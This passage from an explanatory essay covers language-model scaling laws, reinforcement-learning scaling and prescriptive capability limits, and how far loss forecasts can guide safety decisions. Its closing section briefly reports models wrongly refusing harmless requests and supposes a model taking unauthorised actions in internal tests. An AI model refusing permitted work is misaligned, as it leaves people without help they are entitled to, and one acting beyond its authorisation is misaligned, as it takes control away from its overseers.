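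Some people conclude from such figures that returns diminish steeply. Each tenfold increase in spending removes about 30% of the remaining excess loss, so each reduction in nats is smaller than the last. On this view, a developer would often do better to spend the money looking for a more efficient recipe. A compute-equivalent gain of 2 would cut the cost of matching the target run's loss from $270 million to $135 million, and the developer could reuse the recipe in later runs.

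Others argue that a small improvement in loss can bring a large improvement in usefulness. Many tokens are easy for any decent model and others are unpredictable for every model, so the gain may be concentrated on the few that require knowledge or reasoning. Long tasks can magnify the gain further. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, and the larger run cuts this rate by 30%, in line with the excess loss. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 50%, and of completing 500 steps from 0.7% to 3.0%.

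That calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and fall in proportion to excess loss, and nobody has established either as a general rule. Even if both hold, returns diminish in the sense that the number of steps the model can complete half the time would grow by only 43% for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling that number would take about 88 times the compute.

Both sides can accept the same scaling law and still disagree about premise 4, and the answer depends on the task. On the invented benchmark with an S-shaped accuracy curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds 21 points between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP but only 4 points between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A developer can't justify a budget by citing the small exponent or the fact that small differences in loss sometimes matter. It needs a forecast for the tasks its customers care about, which will be subject to all the errors of benchmark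 forecasts.

Even an accurate benchmark forecast doesn't predict how much customers will pay. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its models would recover the extra $243 million within a year if the spending raised revenue by about 2.4%, ignoring the cost of running the model. Whether revenue rises that much depends on competitors, prices and the usefulness of the previous model, none of which can be calculated from loss.

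### What happens after pretraining

People rarely use a model straight from pretraining. Developers first apply post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Suppose a model works carefully through a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts and gets 80% of those right. In the other 90%, it answers immediately and is right 5% of the time. Its overall score is 12.5%. If reinforcement learning raises the share of careful attempts to 95%, the score rises to 76%, although the model is no better at either method. Its loss on web pages hardly changes, because few pages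 contain such problems. The loss may even rise, since the model is no longer training to imitate web pages.

After training, developers can also let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more *inference compute*, the computation spent on running a model. They can also give it tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs its code. Both can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the parameters, and therefore without changing the pretraining loss.

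*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures such improvements as compute-equivalent gains. The method compares a larger model that lacks an enhancement with a smaller one that has it, if possible with the same architecture and training method. If the smaller model does at least as well on a benchmark, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and a search tool matches one trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and no tool, the gain from the tool is at least a factor of 5 on that benchmark, though there might be no gain on another.

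Post-training now uses a large share of the compute for some models. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model in just under four weeks on 6,144 processors, then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors of the same type. A scaling law for pretraining loss does not cover the reinforcement learning, which used about 1.7 times as much processor time as the pretraining.

Post-training can also affect how a developer should pretrain. Microsoft AI let its learning rate decay to a tenth of the peak instead of the more common hundredth, because the smaller decay gave better results after reinforcement learning. A team that chose the schedule by pretraining loss alone could have missed this benefit.

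### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has regularities of its own. In 2025 Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on it and fitted S-shaped curves to the share of held-out problems solved:

score = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fits an S-shaped curve to a model's score as training compute increases. In this curve, R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and B sets the steepness. The paper reports that some training recipes have higher ceilings than others, while many technical details mainly change how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. Using a stable recipe, it predicted the performance of a single run that reached 100,000 GPU-hours.

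Like the loss floor, the ceiling is hard to estimate early. Suppose one curve has an R₀ of 20%, an R_max of 70%, a C_mid of 1,000 processor-hours and a B of 1. A second curve with the same R₀, a ceiling of 90%, a midpoint of 1,917 processor-hours and a B of 0.903 stays within one percentage point of it up to 1,000 processor-hours. At 100,000 processor-hours, the first curve reaches 69.5% and the second 88%. A team has to train well past the midpoint to tell the two curves apart.

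Khatri and colleagues' held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so a good forecast on mathematics problems doesn't show how much the same training will help with legal research.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. He compared two graphs OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

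Ord attributed the rapid early progress to how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing its compute tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

The arithmetic about compute is sound, but the estimated rate is much less certain. OpenAI's graphs had no numbers on their compute axes, the comparison relies heavily on one family of models, and a better training recipe could change the slope. Reflection AI reports that Beam kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning with no sign of a plateau. This doesn't refute Ord, because a score that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute also has no plateau, even though each gain requires ten times as much compute as the last.

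Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training. GPT-5 was still much better at mathematics and programming, so ranking the two models by total training compute would have put them in the wrong order on those skills.

### What post-trained models reach at a given budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how good a model with a given pretraining budget could become, using thousands of published models, most of them post-trained by many different teams. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models at any given compute should fall on or below. The curve therefore estimates what the most successful post-training achieves, while an ordinary scaling law estimates the result of one recipe.

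At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated limits were 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A team is unlikely to reach these scores on its first attempt, because only the top few models do.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits last by fitting each curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where new models exceeded the old limit too often.

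This test is less demanding than it sounds, because it counts how many models exceed the curve, not by how much, and covers only amounts of compute found in both periods. A baseline that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The result supports a stable limit on some tasks for models of familiar sizes, but it doesn't test a forecast for a much larger training run.

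Pretraining compute is a better guide to how much a model will know than to how well it will solve mathematics problems after post-training. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Models straight from pretraining were already near the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

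### Safety decisions

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI argued that knowing a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. It planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

A developer who could reliably forecast a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems, could build safeguards in advance or decide not to start the run. This is the most demanding use of premise 4 because the relevant tasks are often hard to score, earlier models may fail all of them, and an underestimate could be much more harmful than an overestimate. The forecast would also have to allow for post-training, tools and inference compute that the developer may not have chosen yet.

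There is little public evidence that forecasts of dangerous capabilities have become common. Marin publishes forecasts before its runs finish, but they cover loss and ordinary benchmarks. Reflection AI published its successful prediction of Beam's pretraining performance together with the finished model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. For biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, Reflection AI relied on assessments of the model itself. Developers may make such forecasts privately, but outsiders can't check them.

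A loss forecast can still help a developer plan its safety tests. If a new run uses 10 times the compute of the last one and a recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, its loss should match that of a run with 20 times the compute under the old recipe. The developer can then expect a larger change than from the extra compute alone, and schedule tests at several points during training. The forecast is a reason to look for new capabilities, but it doesn't predict which ones will appear.

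Some safety questions, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or keeps to the task it was given, aren't about capability. The answers depend heavily on post-training, and two models with the same pretraining loss can behave very differently. Scale may matter too. Reflection AI applied the same safety training to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, and the larger one wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests. However, two models are not enough to fit a curve.

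Developers therefore have to test the finished model with the tools and the amount of inference compute that users will have, and test it again when either changes. Suppose a developer shelves a finished model because it sometimes took actions it was not authorised to take in internal tests. The developer could not have predicted this even from a perfect forecast of the model's pretraining loss.
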